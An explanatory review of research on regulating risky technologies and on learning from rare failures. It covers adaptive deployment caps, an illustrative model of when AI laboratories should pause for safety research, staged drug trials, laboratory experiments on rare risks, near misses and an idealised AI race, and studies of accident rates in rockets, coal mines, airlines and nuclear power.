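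An adaptive speed limit also doesn't require the regulator to make a promise it might later regret. A regulator that threatens a permanent ban after any accident may want to relent once it understands the cause, and a firm that expects this will not take the threat seriously. Under an adaptive speed limit, the regulator would choose the same cap at each date even if it were free to change it. Koh and Sanguanmoo show that when the technology can take only a finite number of levels, the adaptive speed limit is the only policy that both has this property and gives the best guarantee.

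The regulator has to observe the scale of deployment, weigh benefits against harms, and understand how its own evidence will develop. It must also be right in assuming that the firm knows at least as much as the regulator does and is no more cautious than society. It does not have to know what the firm knows or exactly what the firm wants.

A common objection to regulation is that officials learn no faster than the companies they regulate, and usually more slowly. The speed limit's guarantee still holds when this is true, but society may lose some of the product's benefits. Even if a firm's private tests have shown that its product is safe, the limit stays where it is until the regulator has its own evidence, and a regulator that learns nothing never has a reason to change it. The guarantee concerns the worst case, so a policy that got the firm to reveal what it knows might do better on average.

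Koh and Sanguanmoo argued in June 2026 that the 2023 open letter calling for a pause on large AI experiments had been premature, because more powerful systems had not caused significant harm and building them had taught people a great deal. This is a fair argument about common harms, but if disasters are rare, three years without one would be likely whether or not the systems were dangerous.

### When to pause and learn first

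A speed limit binds only the firms that a regulator can reach, and a rival abroad may use the delay to catch up. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) therefore models a regulator of AI laboratories that must cap the hazard rate in every month and also prevent any stage of development from arriving more than a year late. The year represents the time a rival would need to catch up. The model does not include strategic racing between firms.

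Waiting has a different purpose here. Acemoglu and Lensman's society waits to find out whether a technology is dangerous, whereas Gan's laboratories use the time for safety research that makes every later system less dangerous. A pause adds knowledge but also leaves people exposed to the existing system. The value of one more month of pause is approximately

m × A − w

where m is the fraction of later hazard that a month of research removes, A is the total hazard still ahead, and w is the monthly hazard of standing still.

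Gan calculates this for a hypothetical scenario from his work on races, where the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 75 percent. At the start, m is 0.086, A is 1.386 and w is 0.002, so a month's pause reduces total hazard by 0.117. By month 16, a month's pause would increase total hazard, because the current system is already dangerous and little development remains that new knowledge could make safer. A year's pause is therefore best taken at the beginning. If the laboratories spend that year on safety research, the chance of catastrophe falls to 15 percent.

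Pausing later is better if researchers need to study advanced systems. Suppose safety research becomes three times as productive by the end of the period, and half of what people learn at the start no longer applies by then. The best time to pause moves to about month 9, but this only lowers the chance of catastrophe to 27 percent, from 30 percent for a pause at the start.

The promises narrow the choice further. Without safety research, the final system's hazard would be 57 times the ceiling. If laboratories devoted all their computing power to safety research, they would need at least 17 of the 30 months before the deadline to bring the hazard down to the ceiling. If safety research were less than 57 percent as productive as Gan assumes, no policy could meet both promises.

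One policy that can work is to spend the first year entirely on safety research and then develop at the original pace. Computing power keeps growing, so development then uses only an eighth of it instead of half, leaving more for safety. The policy meets both promises if safety research is at least 69 percent as productive as assumed, and at that level the chance of catastrophe is 8 percent. But customers get no service for 30 months and lose 13 percent of the value they would otherwise have received over five years. If the regulator can be sure that research is at least as productive as assumed, seven and a half months of learning are enough, and customers lose about 4 percent.

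These figures are illustrative, as are those in Gan's work on races. Nobody has measured how much safety research reduces the chance of a catastrophe. If safety research has no effect, a limit on research that lengthened development from 18 months to 30 would raise that chance by 5.4 percentage points in this scenario.

The ceiling is also hard to check. It allows each of three companies a hazard of about 1.6 percent a month. By the rule of three, an assessor relying on a company's record would need about fifteen years without a catastrophe to confirm that the company was within that limit.

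### Staged trials of new drugs

Medicine already releases new drugs in stages, exposing more people as evidence accumulates, much as an adaptive speed limit would. A company usually gives a new drug first to a few dozen volunteers, often healthy people, to find a safe dose. It then tests the drug on up to a few hundred patients, and after that on several hundred to a few thousand, whom it compares with patients receiving another treatment or a placebo. A regulator decides only after these trials whether doctors may prescribe the drug generally, and reports of side effects continue to come in afterwards.

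Staged deployment can also include waiting between stages to learn about the risk. In March 2006, doctors in London gave an experimental antibody called TGN1412 to six healthy men within a couple of hours. All six suffered organ failure but survived. Regulators have since advised researchers to give such drugs to one person first and watch for a reaction before treating the next. This causes a short delay but exposes fewer people.

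The rule of three gives the smallest risk that each stage of trials can probably rule out. If none of 60 volunteers has a serious reaction, the risk is probably below 1 in 20, and if none of 3,000 patients does, it is probably below 1 in 1,000. Rarer side effects usually emerge only after approval. In 1998 American regulators licensed RotaShield, a vaccine against rotavirus, which causes severe diarrhoea in infants, after about 10,000 infants had received it in trials. Within a year doctors were reporting cases of a dangerous bowel obstruction, later estimated at roughly 1 in 10,000 vaccinated infants, and the maker withdrew the vaccine. The makers of the next two rotavirus vaccines each ran a trial with more than 60,000 infants. About half of them received the vaccine, which is close to the 30,000 that the rule of three requires to test for a risk of 1 in 10,000.

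The larger trials took years, and rotavirus was then killing several hundred thousand children a year, mostly in poor countries. For many of those children, the withdrawn vaccine would have been much safer than no vaccine. Regulators also face pressure to decide quickly, and review deadlines may affect how safely they approve drugs.

Kellogg Insight's *The Dos and Don'ts of Regulating AI* (2024), an account of earlier work by Guerreiro and colleagues, reports that requiring safety tests like clinical trials would probably not be an effective check on AI if it were the only policy. Drug trials have advantages that trials of other technologies may lack. A bad reaction usually harms only one patient, doctors can stop the treatment, and every company that wants to sell in a country must pass the same stages, so none can get ahead there by skipping them. If a single accident with a technology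 could harm everyone, keeping the trial small would not limit the damage in the same way.

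## Laboratory experiments on rare risks and on races

Most of the models described so far assume that people revise their beliefs correctly and choose whatever has the highest expected value. Psychologists and economists have tested how people actually behave, usually by paying students or online volunteers small sums to make choices on a screen. Some of these experiments concern rare events, and others put players in a race against a rival.

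### Reading the odds or finding them out

In *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*, Hertwig, Barron and colleagues (2004) ask whether people treat a rare risk differently when they know it from experience. Their example is the vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough, after which about 1 child in 14,000 has a seizure. A parent deciding whether to vaccinate a child can read that figure. A doctor can read it too, but has also vaccinated many children and has probably never seen a seizure.

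They gave 100 students in Haifa choices between two options. Half the students read the possible payoffs and their odds. The others saw two buttons, and each click on a button showed one outcome drawn at random from that option. These students could click as often as they liked, at no cost, before choosing an option for a single draw that counted. Each point was worth 2 cents. The table gives the results for the four problems in which one option had a guaranteed payoff.

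| Choice | Took the gamble after reading the odds | Took the gamble after sampling |
|---|---|---|
| 80 percent chance of winning 4, or a certain 3 | 36% | 88% |
| 10 percent chance of winning 32, or a certain 3 | 48% | 20% |
| 80 percent chance of losing 4, or a certain loss of 3 | 72% | 44% |
| 10 percent chance of losing 32, or a certain loss of 3 | 36% | 72% |

In every row, the students who sampled chose as if the less likely outcome mattered less. In the last row, which is the closest to a rare failure, sampling doubled the share of students who took the gamble. Across all six problems in the experiment, the two groups differed by an average of 36 percentage points.

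Much of this difference comes from small samples. The typical student clicked 15 times, or about seven times on each button. Someone who draws seven times has a 48 percent chance of never seeing an outcome that occurs one time in ten. People who draw more often are still more likely to see a rare outcome too rarely than too often. If 1,000 people each draw 20 times, about 392 will see a one-in-ten outcome less than twice, 285 exactly twice, and 323 more often. In the experiment, 78 percent of students saw the rare outcome less often than its odds implied. All 12 students who saw the loss of 32 too rarely took that gamble, compared with 6 of the other 13.

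These students may have reasoned well from what they saw. It is harder to say whether people would still neglect rare outcomes if their samples were accurate.

### What remains when the sample is accurate

Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig (2018), in *A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap*, combined 80 datasets from experiments with free sampling. The datasets covered 4,400 people who made about 45,000 choices after sampling and 2,208 people who made about 31,000 after reading the odds. The average gap between the two groups' choices was 9.7 percentage points on one measure and 13.4 on another, much smaller than in the Haifa experiment.

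The size of the gap depended heavily on whether one of the options was certain. When people chose between a gamble and a certain outcome, the gap was about 20 points, and it grew as the rare outcome became rarer. When both options were gambles, the gap almost vanished on the first measure and shrank on the second. A plant owner who can leave a reactor off has something like a certain alternative, but a competitor in a race may not, because holding back is also a gamble on what the rival does.

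Small samples were the largest cause of the gap. People typically drew 20 times, and in 36 percent of cases they never saw at least one of the possible outcomes. Researchers have tried to remove this cause by making people draw 100 times, or by describing to one person the exact frequencies another had seen. In such studies the gap ranged from 3.5 to 26.1 points and averaged 14.8. But these methods can distort the choice. For instance, if the first person never saw the rare prize, the second has to choose between getting 0 for sure and getting 3 for sure.

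Wulff and colleagues searched the existing data for choices made by people whose samples happened to be accurate to within a tenth of the true odds. They found 3,681 such choices, and a gap remained in five of the six problems with enough data to check, so small samples do not explain the whole gap.

Researchers disagree about whether people also neglect rare events because they give more weight to recent outcomes, which seldom include a rare event. In the Haifa experiment, the second half of a student's draws predicted 75 percent of choices and the first half only 59 percent, which suggested that recent outcomes do carry more weight. But Wulff and colleagues found this pattern only where people decided for themselves when to stop drawing. People may stop once they have seen an outcome that convinces them, which would make their last draws agree with their choice.

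Klingebiel and Zhu (2023), in *Sample decisions with description and experience*, suggest instead that people who have drawn 20 times may choose differently from people who have been told the odds because they cannot be as sure of them. Ludvig and Spetch (2011), in *Of Black Swans and Tossed Coins*, found that description and experience led to different choices even in 50/50 gambles, so rarity does not fully explain the difference either.

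Disasters are rare but also extreme, and their extremity may make people neglect them less. *Rare and extreme outcomes in risky choice* reports that people gave a rare outcome more weight if it was also one of the most extreme they had experienced. Rarity had a considerably larger effect than extremity.

Most of this research counts an event as rare if its chance is one in five or less, a threshold far above the accident rate of airliners. If a technology fails once in 100,000 uses, more than 99.9 percent of people who try it 20 times will never see a failure. Small samples then explain almost all neglect of the risk, and people can know of the danger only if somebody describes it to them. Even a description may lose its effect. In other experiments, people knew they were choosing between a certain loss of 1 and a 1 in 20 chance of losing 20. Most took the certain loss at first, but after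 fewer than five rounds of seeing the results, most preferred the gamble.

### The hot stove effect

In the laboratory, people can click a button to look at an option without risking anything, but elsewhere they often learn about an option by using it, and they stop using it if it does badly. Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, showed that this makes people too pessimistic about risky and unfamiliar options. They called this the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's remark that a cat that has sat on a hot stove lid will not sit on a cold one either.

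Suppose that a new tool gains its user 10 on 60 percent of occasions and loses 10 on the rest, for an average gain of 2, and that each user gives it up for good once total losses exceed total gains. Two thirds of users will eventually give up the tool, although it is worth keeping. People who overrate a tool keep using it and discover their mistake, but people who underrate it stop collecting the evidence that would change their minds. Denrell (2024), in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, proved that the bias remains when people use the disappointing option less instead of giving it up. Even among people who apply Bayes' theorem correctly, most end up underestimating the option.

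Rare disasters produce the opposite error, at least for a long time. Suppose that a machine gains 1 on each normal run, but one run in 500 causes an accident that costs 1,000. On average, the machine loses about 1 per run. After 100 runs, 82 percent of operators have not had an accident, and after 346 runs, half still have not. These operators overestimate the machine's value, so they keep running it and discover their mistake only when they have an accident.

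An operator who has an early accident may become too cautious. If the accident cost only 100, the machine would be worth running, with an average gain of about 0.8. Yet 18 percent of operators would have an accident within the first 100 runs and lose more than they had gained. Those who then gave up would never learn that the machine was worth running, which is the kind of mistake Wildavsky worried about.

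Denrell and March found that slower or less precise learners are less likely to reject a good option after a few bad results, but they also stay longer with bad ones. A company that dismisses one accident as bad luck is therefore less prone to this "hot stove effect", but takes longer to notice a dangerous design.

### Near misses in the laboratory

Operators who have had no accidents may still have had near misses, and how they interpret those near misses determines whether they become more careful. Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, asked students and NASA employees and contractors to rate a project manager whose mission had succeeded, failed, or escaped failure by luck. Participants rated the manager about as highly after the lucky escape as after the success, and significantly lower after the failure. An organisation that judged its staff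 this way would give managers little reason to change poor decisions that happened to turn out well.

Dillon and Tinsley asked participants to run a simulated Mars rover day by day, at some risk of damaging its wheels. Everyone saw data on how often the wheels failed, and some also read about earlier near misses. Those who read about the near misses made riskier choices.

Some reassurance can be reasonable, because wheels that have survived a danger are slightly more likely to be sturdy, as a plant with a clean record is slightly more likely to be safe. But Dillon and Tinsley concluded that people felt safer without necessarily lowering their estimate of the odds. They suggested that people feel risk by association but estimate it by following a rule. If so, telling people the correct failure rate may not make them careful again.

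A near miss can make people more or less cautious, depending on how they interpret it. *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin, 2012) examined decisions about leaving home before a hurricane, taking a Caribbean cruise in hurricane season and drilling for oil in deep water. Participants varied in how much real experience they had of such hazards. Those who saw an earlier near miss as a disaster that did not happen underestimated the danger and took fewer precautions, while those who saw it as a disaster that almost happened took more.

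A family whose house has come through three hurricanes undamaged may decide that the house is sturdy. If they remember that a tree just missed the bedroom in one of those storms, the same record looks like a series of lucky escapes. The experimenters could choose which impression to give, but people at work usually have to interpret the record themselves, and those with a deadline may prefer to believe it shows they are safe.

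### A laboratory race between two companies

Competition can also make people spend less time learning. Wulff and colleagues list an experiment in which a rival could take the better of two options first. Players facing a rival typically looked at one outcome before choosing, whereas people on their own looked at 18. A player who waits to learn more may lose the better option to the rival, as in the race models where waiting lets a rival deploy first.

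In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han studied whether players in a race would give up safety. They recruited 471 people online and used the choices of 338 in their main analysis. They excluded most of the others for running out of time or failing a test on the rules. Players competed in pairs, and each played a company racing for technological supremacy. In every round, both chose at the same time between safe development, which moved them forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved them one and a half.

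Unsafe development also paid more in each round. Two safe players earned 1 unit each, and two unsafe players earned 2 each. When an unsafe player faced a safe one, the unsafe player earned 2.4 and the safe player earned 0.6. The race lasted at least five rounds. From the fifth round on, it had a 20 percent chance of ending after each round, so it lasted nine rounds on average. The player who was ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and players who tied got 50 each.

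The winner could then suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the winner's share of unsafe moves multiplied by a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group. A player who made half of all moves unsafely in the 60 percent group would therefore face a 30 percent chance. The loser faced no such risk, and players who tied both did. The rules give these expected earnings:

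| Maximum risk of a setback | Both always safe | Both always unsafe | Always safe against a rival who is always unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 59 | 61 | 5 |
| 60 percent | 59 | 27 | 5 |
| 90 percent | 59 | 7 | 5 |

At the two higher levels of risk, the players did much better if both stayed safe. But one unsafe move could be enough to win. In a nine-round race with a 90 percent maximum, a player who made one unsafe move against a rival who made none could expect about 99 units instead of 59.

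Fernández Domingos and Han preregistered their main predictions, meaning that they published them before collecting the data so that they could not choose hypotheses to fit the results. They predicted that players would play more safely when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent, and that players' attitudes to risk, as measured by an earlier choice between gambles, would affect how often they moved unsafely. Players made unsafe moves 56 percent of the time at both levels of risk, and their attitudes to risk did not predict their behaviour.

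The researchers added the group with a 10 percent maximum after seeing that many players began unsafely. In this group, 64 percent of moves were unsafe, a small but statistically significant difference from the group with a 60 percent maximum. The comparison is imperfect because the groups played on different dates, and South Africans made up 69 percent of the first group but 23 percent of the second. The difference in unsafe moves was no longer significant in the main analysis, which controlled for nationality and other characteristics.

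### Rivals' moves and falling behind

After their predictions failed, Fernández Domingos and Han searched the data for other patterns. This is useful for finding new hypotheses, but some patterns found this way will be due to chance.

Most clearly, players tended to make an unsafe move after their rival had made one. Suppose a player who has just moved safely has a 50 percent chance of making an unsafe move next. In the main analysis, that chance would be about 65 percent if the rival had just moved unsafely. The effect is weaker in the preregistered analysis, which accounts for some pairs being generally more reckless than others. There, the chance rises only to about 57 percent, and the difference narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance.

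The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just moved safely, each extra step of lead would lower a 50 percent chance of an unsafe move to about 43 percent. This effect is only just statistically significant, and it loses significance if the analysis leaves out the player's first-round move. Among players who had just made an unsafe move, the estimated effect is reversed, with those who were ahead slightly more likely to make another.

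The rules may also explain why players who fell behind moved unsafely. Only winners and players who tied could suffer a setback, so a player too far behind to catch up could move unsafely without risk and earn 1.4 units more per round. Such a player might have been responding to this incentive rather than to a fear of losing.

Fernández Domingos and Han also compared four simple strategies. In two, a player always made the same move, and in the other two, a player opened with either a safe or an unsafe move and then copied the rival. With a maximum risk of 90 percent, the only equilibrium was for players to start safely and then copy, which would have kept both safe throughout. Real players were much less careful, and the researchers could match their behaviour only by assuming a good deal of randomness.

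In this experiment, a setback never reduced the rival's earnings, whereas in most of the race models described earlier a disaster harms every competitor. The experiment therefore cannot show whether people hold back when their own recklessness could ruin everyone, or whether they hurry because they expect a rival to cause the disaster anyway, as in Tan's model. The players also saw their exact risk in every round, and it was often large, so they had nothing to learn about the danger, unlike the operators of a technology that seldom fails.

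### Tournaments and patent races

Every player in that experiment had a rival, so it cannot show how much of the risk-taking was due to competition. Experiments on tournaments, in which people earn prizes for their rank, provide more direct evidence. According to Fernández Domingos and Han, these experiments find that people often take more risks when doing so could improve their rank, when they are unlikely to win, or when most of the reward goes to the winner.

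These motives follow from how a tournament awards prizes. Suppose that only the top score wins a prize, and a player expects to score 50 against a rival's 60. A gamble that gives either 0 or 100 with equal chances has the same average score, but it raises the player's chance of winning from zero to one half. Scoring 0 leaves the player no worse off than scoring 50, since neither score wins the prize.

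The results vary with the rules, the players' gender and whether they won or lost earlier contests. Those furthest behind do not always take the most risk. In a 2012 study of professional weightlifters, Genakos and Pagliero found that the competitors just behind the leaders took the most risk in choosing weights.

In a patent-race experiment that Daniel Zizzo ran in 2002, players repeatedly invested money to advance towards a prize, and luck affected how far they got. Their investments only partly matched the theory he was testing. The experiment is evidence about how hard people race, but not about how careful they are, because players risked only their money and could not cause an accident.

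### Small stakes and single players

The sums in these experiments were small. A loss of 32 points in Haifa cost a student 64 cents, and the online racers could earn a bonus of at most £5. People take more care when more is at stake. In one experiment that Wulff and colleagues cover, payments ten times as large raised the typical number of draws from 11 to 33. The gap between experience and description was still 13 percentage points, and 33 draws would almost never reveal a failure that happens once in 100,000 uses. Even the results with larger payments are a poor guide to how people behave when a mistake could bankrupt a company or kill someone.

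The players also decided alone, within minutes and for themselves. A company can pool records from many sites and employ engineers to read accident reports, so it may know of dangers that none of its staff has ever seen. Inspectors and insurers may also press it to act on those dangers. But a company can also reward a manager for launching on time, even if the accident happens after a successor has taken over. In the laboratory race, players who won by making unsafe choices risked their own winnings, so they had a reason for caution that such a manager would lack.

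## Industry records: whether accident rates fall after failures

After a serious accident, organisations usually investigate, rewrite procedures and train new staff in the lessons. To check whether this works, several researchers have used industry-wide records to see if an organisation that has had a failure becomes less likely to have another.

### Rocket launches

Madsen and Desai (2010), in *Failing to Learn?*, studied the companies and government agencies that launch rockets into orbit. According to strategy+business' *Making the Most of Failure*, their data covered more than 4,600 launches, including 426 failures, in nine countries between 1957 and 2004. They estimated how the chance of a failed launch depended on the organisation's earlier successes and failures, and found that organisations with past failures were less likely to fail again. They found little significant learning from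 success, although, according to University of Colorado Denver's *Business School researcher finds organizations learn more from failure than success* (2010), they thought it might happen in other industries.

Their model also allowed for forgetting. After a year, organisations still had 89 percent of what they had learned from failures but only 34 percent of what they had learned from successes. If those rates stay constant, organisations lose half of what they learned from a failure in about six years and half of what they learned from a success in about eight months.

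Organisations learned little from small failures and near misses. In 2002 a piece of insulating foam came off the space shuttle Atlantis during launch and damaged a booster. The damage did not affect the mission, and NASA did little to investigate. Early in 2003 damage from another piece of foam destroyed the shuttle Columbia and killed its crew of seven, and investigators recommended 29 changes.

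These results concern failures that are more common than in most risky technologies. NASA counted 142 failures in 2,309 orbital launches between 1989 and 2017, or 1 in 16. At that rate, an organisation that launches ten rockets a year can expect a failure about every 19 months, so it usually has a fairly recent one to study. The Aerospace Corporation, which predicts launch reliability, also finds that rockets become more reliable as their makers gain experience with a family of vehicles. But engineers can also find defects in successful flights, so an improving record doesn't prove that failures caused the improvement.

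### The pace of launches

In *Take Your Time?*, Desai and Madsen (2022) used the industry's history from 1957 to 2017 to ask whether organisations learn better by launching quickly or by leaving more time between launches. A crew that launches every month has less time to forget what it did last time, but it may repeat its mistakes if engineers have not yet understood the last flight.

Desai and Madsen found that a faster pace generally helps organisations learn, but that a slower pace is better when the launch is new or complex, or when the organisation has recently had a failure. The finding supports learning by doing for routine activities, but gives much less support for deploying an unfamiliar technology rapidly. It also suggests that a pause is most useful just after an accident, which may be when a firm has fallen behind its rivals and most wants to hurry.

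It is hard to be sure that pace causes these differences, because reliability may partly explain the pace. An organisation with a reliable rocket attracts more customers and can launch more often. The finding also concerns launches that give a clear result within minutes or hours. The operators of a chemical plant that doubles its output may wait decades to find out whether it has become more dangerous.

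### Coal mines and forgetting

Fatal accidents at any one coal mine are much rarer than failed launches. Madsen (2009), in *These Lives Will Not Be Lost in Vain*, examined fatal accidents in American coal mines from 1983 to 2006. According to BYU News' *On 2-year-anniversary of disaster, BYU study on mine safety finds Crandall Canyon*, the data included 938 fatal accidents at 20,864 mines, and an average mine would have one about every 250 years.

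- A fatal accident lowered the chance of another at the same mine by about 85 percent over the next two years. The effect then faded and was gone after about five years.
- A minor accident lowered the chance of a fatal one at the same mine by 7 percent for a year.
- A fatal accident at one mine lowered the chance of another at any American mine by about 2.5 to 3 percent.

Madsen had expected the lessons of an accident to last longer at a mine. He could not tell from the data why they were lost, but he pointed out that 37 percent of the industry's workers leave their jobs each year. If every worker is equally likely to leave, only about one in ten of those present at an accident will still be there five years later. A mine that has a fatal accident once in 250 years and operates more carefully for five years afterwards is operating more carefully only about 2 percent of the time.

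The 85 percent figure probably rests on few cases. If every mine had the average risk, 938 accidents would be followed by only seven or eight more at the same mines within two years, and an 85 percent reduction would leave about one. The real numbers are probably higher, because large or dangerous mines have more accidents, but a few more or fewer accidents could still change the estimate substantially.

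The effect on other mines looks small but could matter more than the effect at the mine that had the accident. American mines had about 39 fatal accidents a year, so a 2.5 percent reduction would prevent about one a year, while an 85 percent reduction at a single average mine would prevent about one every 300 years. However, the reductions cannot simply accumulate, because if each accident lowered the national risk by a further 2.5 percent, a single year's accidents would cut it by more than 60 percent. Madsen's figures are therefore some evidence that mines learn from one another, but not a reliable measure of how much.

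### Airlines and the variety of their accidents

Haunschild and Sullivan (2002), in *Learning from Complexity*, asked whether the kind of accident an airline has affects how much it learns. They studied 310 American airlines, which had 1,346 accidents and incidents from 1983 to 1997. Accidents were events that killed or seriously injured someone or substantially damaged an aircraft, while incidents were less serious events that affected safety or could have.

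They sorted the causes into 23 types and measured how varied each airline's causes had been over the previous three years, giving recent events more weight. One Southwest accident had many causes. The airliner sucked birds into an engine, the pilot rejected the take-off improperly, and a flight attendant ordered an evacuation without telling the captain or the other attendants. Investigators also blamed the airline for failing to train its crews together. A Delta accident, in which turbulence injured a flight attendant who had not sat down when the pilot gave a warning, had only one cause.

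Airlines had fewer accidents and incidents later if their earlier ones had more varied causes. The average rate was about 4 per 100,000 departures. A typical difference in the variety of causes within each event was associated with about 0.9 fewer per 100,000, and a typical difference in variety across events with about 1.7 fewer.

An airline executive gave Haunschild and Sullivan an example of how dissimilar accidents might help an airline learn. His airline had two accidents within a year. In one, a pilot took off without removing ice from the plane. In the other, mechanics forgot to replace the engine drive covers, and both engines lost oil in flight. Because the accidents looked so different, the airline searched for something they had in common instead of blaming the pilot and the mechanics separately. It found a culture in which everyone hurried to get planes away on time.

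The number of past events mattered much less than their variety. One extra accident or incident in the previous year lowered an airline's rate by only about 0.04 per 100,000 departures, and that effect lost statistical significance once Haunschild and Sullivan controlled for variety. Variety mainly helped airlines that flew few types of aircraft. The rates of airlines with mixed fleets fell as the industry gained experience, possibly because they learned from other airlines or because everyone's equipment improved.

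Large airlines have plenty of accidents and incidents to study, even though flying is very safe. Between 1986 and 1996 the nine largest American airlines averaged 3.1 accidents and 18 serious incidents each per year, while fatal accidents happened only about once in 3 million flights. A small airline may go years without any. In about a third of the yearly records, the airline had had no accident or incident in the previous three years. Haunschild and Sullivan could not measure variety in those records, so they had to leave them out of their main comparison and correct statistically for the omission. Their results therefore provide little evidence about how an organisation learns when nothing has gone wrong.

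### When random data seem to learn

In *The Empirics of Learning from Failure*, Bennett and Snyder (2017) found a serious problem with the usual way of measuring how organisations learn from failure. They noticed that statistical studies tend to find strong learning, while researchers who observe organisations directly tend to find very little. One study of nurses, for example, concluded that hospitals did not learn from the errors their staff encountered every day.

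The usual method fits an equation of this form to the record:

chance of failure now = a + b × (past successes) + c × (past failures)

If c is negative, past failures seem to make another failure less likely, and researchers take this as evidence of learning. Bennett and Snyder showed that the equation tends to produce a negative c even when nobody has learned anything.

Suppose someone rolls a die many times, counts every six as a failure and every other number as a success, and groups the rolls by how many sixes came before them. Each complete group ends with its only six. Within a group, the number of past failures stays the same while the number of past successes rises until the failure occurs, so the equation estimates that past successes make failure more likely. But sixes do not become more common as the game goes on, so the equation must offset the growing number of successes by giving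 past failures a negative effect. Failures therefore appear to produce learning, even though the chance of rolling a six is constant.

The false result also looks reliable because running totals of successes and failures drift up over time instead of varying around a fixed average, and the standard test of statistical significance does not work properly for such totals. Bennett and Snyder simulated 1,000 sets of 1,000 attempts, each attempt with a constant 1 percent chance of failure. Significant effects should have appeared in about 5 percent of the sets, but they appeared in far more. In one set, each past failure seemed to lower the chance of another by three percentage points, although the true chance was always 1 percent.

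Bennett and Snyder then studied American liver transplants between 1989 and 2011. They counted an operation as a failure if the patient died within a day, as about 1 percent did. With the usual method, each past death at a transplant centre seemed to lower the risk to later patients by about 0.17 percentage points. When they replaced the real deaths with random ones, the apparent effect was twice as large.

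As an alternative, they proposed counting only the failures in a short, fixed number of recent attempts. In simulated data, this method found no learning where there was none and about the right amount where they had added some. In the transplant records, it found no direct evidence of learning. If anything, a patient was more likely to die within a day if the previous patient at the same centre had done so. The estimated increase was 0.74 percentage points, with a wide margin of error. Deaths in the nine operations before that one made no clear difference.

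This test can miss some kinds of learning. A hospital may need months to change a procedure, and by then the death has dropped out of the short count. If a centre is short of experienced staff for a few weeks, several patients may die close together, which could hide any learning from the first death. Bennett and Snyder said that their results did not rule out learning from failure.

### Which results are in doubt

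Bennett and Snyder listed four earlier studies that used similar equations, on railways, heart surgeons, rockets (Madsen and Desai), and airlines (Haunschild and Sullivan). They did not rerun any of the studies, and they warned that extra variables or adjustments might have reduced the problem.

Of the three studies, the rocket study is the most vulnerable to this error, because it compared running totals of successes and failures and reported the pattern that the error produces. It gives older launches less weight to allow for forgetting, which may reduce the error. Researchers could find out by how much if they applied the same model to launches with random outcomes. The later result on pace needs the same check, because it also depends on whether organisations learn from their launches.

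The airline study is less vulnerable to this criticism because its main analysis counted events over three years instead of over an airline's lifetime, and its central claim concerned the variety of causes. But airlines with more events also tend to have more varied ones, so some of the benefit of variety may come from the number of events. An airline will also probably do better after an unusually bad few years by chance alone.

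Madsen's coal study isn't on the list, and an ever-growing total would not produce its finding that the effect fades over five years. The study of heart surgeons found that individual surgeons did better after their own successes and worse after their own failures. This is the opposite of the false pattern, so the error in the equation cannot easily explain it. It also conflicts with the claim that failure is more instructive than success.

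### Nuclear accidents

Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette (2017), in *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings*, collected 175 incidents and accidents in the nuclear industry, about twice as many as the previous best data set contained. They found that accidents costing more than $20 million became less frequent from the 1970s onwards, with a significant drop after the 1986 reactor explosion at Chernobyl. The rate then settled at about 0.003 per reactor per year, or just over one accident a year worldwide.

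After Three Mile Island in 1979, the median cost of nuclear accidents became about 3.5 times smaller, but the tail of very large losses became extremely heavy. Wheatley and colleagues estimated that the chance of exceeding a given loss falls with roughly the 0.55th power of its size, so about 28 percent of the accidents above any given cost exceed ten times that cost. On that estimate, the expected damage is infinite. In their data, Chernobyl and the 2011 accident at Fukushima in Japan cost nearly five times as much as the other 173 events combined.

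The pattern fits an industry that learned to contain ordinary accidents but not the largest ones. However, estimates of the tail depend mostly on two accidents, both after 1979, and the tail could have been very heavy before then without producing a disaster. Wheatley and colleagues estimated that the chance of another accident at least as costly as Fukushima would reach 50 percent in 60 to 150 years, a range that shows how uncertain the estimate is.

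Hofert and Wüthrich (2013), in *Statistical Review of Nuclear Power Accidents*, analysed an earlier version of the data, with 102 accidents. They estimated that accident frequency fell by about 1.4 percent a year between 1970 and 2011, with a standard error almost as large, and found no decline after 1988. This is consistent with the later study, which places much of the improvement before or just after Chernobyl.

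Hofert and Wüthrich also found reasons to distrust the data. More than half of the accidents costing less than $20 million came from the United States, which suggests that Americans reported small events more readily. Americans also reported an unusually large number after Three Mile Island, perhaps because the accident had made people more alert. All the recorded Asian accidents happened in India or Japan. A country that hides its accidents can therefore appear safer than it is, and changes in reporting can be mistaken for changes in safety.

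Their estimates were still far less reassuring than those of some engineering studies. The frequencies and costs they fitted imply that an average reactor would have an accident costing more than $1 billion about once in 4,500 years. An engineering study of the Mühleberg plant in Switzerland had estimated about one such accident in a million years. Mühleberg may have been safer than average, but that alone is hard to accept as the explanation for a gap of more than 200 times.

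In *Comprehensive Empirical Assessment of Nuclear Power Risks*, Sornette and Ayoub (2022) used what they describe as the largest open database of accident precursors and modeled how each event could have become an accident. They concluded that 95 percent of the risk comes from causes outside the plant, such as the tsunami that flooded Fukushima. They calculated that new designs that deal with these causes could reduce accidents on the scale of Fukushima to about one every 300 years worldwide. These results depend on the models as well as the records. If they are right, people can learn little about the main danger from years of smooth operation without a flood or earthquake.

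### Sharing reports across an industry

When a failure is new to the organisation it harms, another organisation may already have seen how it begins. In September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio. The operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling, but the reactor was running at low power and they corrected the mistake in time. Eighteen months later, the same kind of valve stuck open at Three Mile Island while the reactor was running at nearly full power. The operators there had not been told about Davis-Besse, and they made a similar mistake.

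In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people on board, after its crew misunderstood an instruction about the approach. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had narrowly missed the mountain on the same approach. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA.

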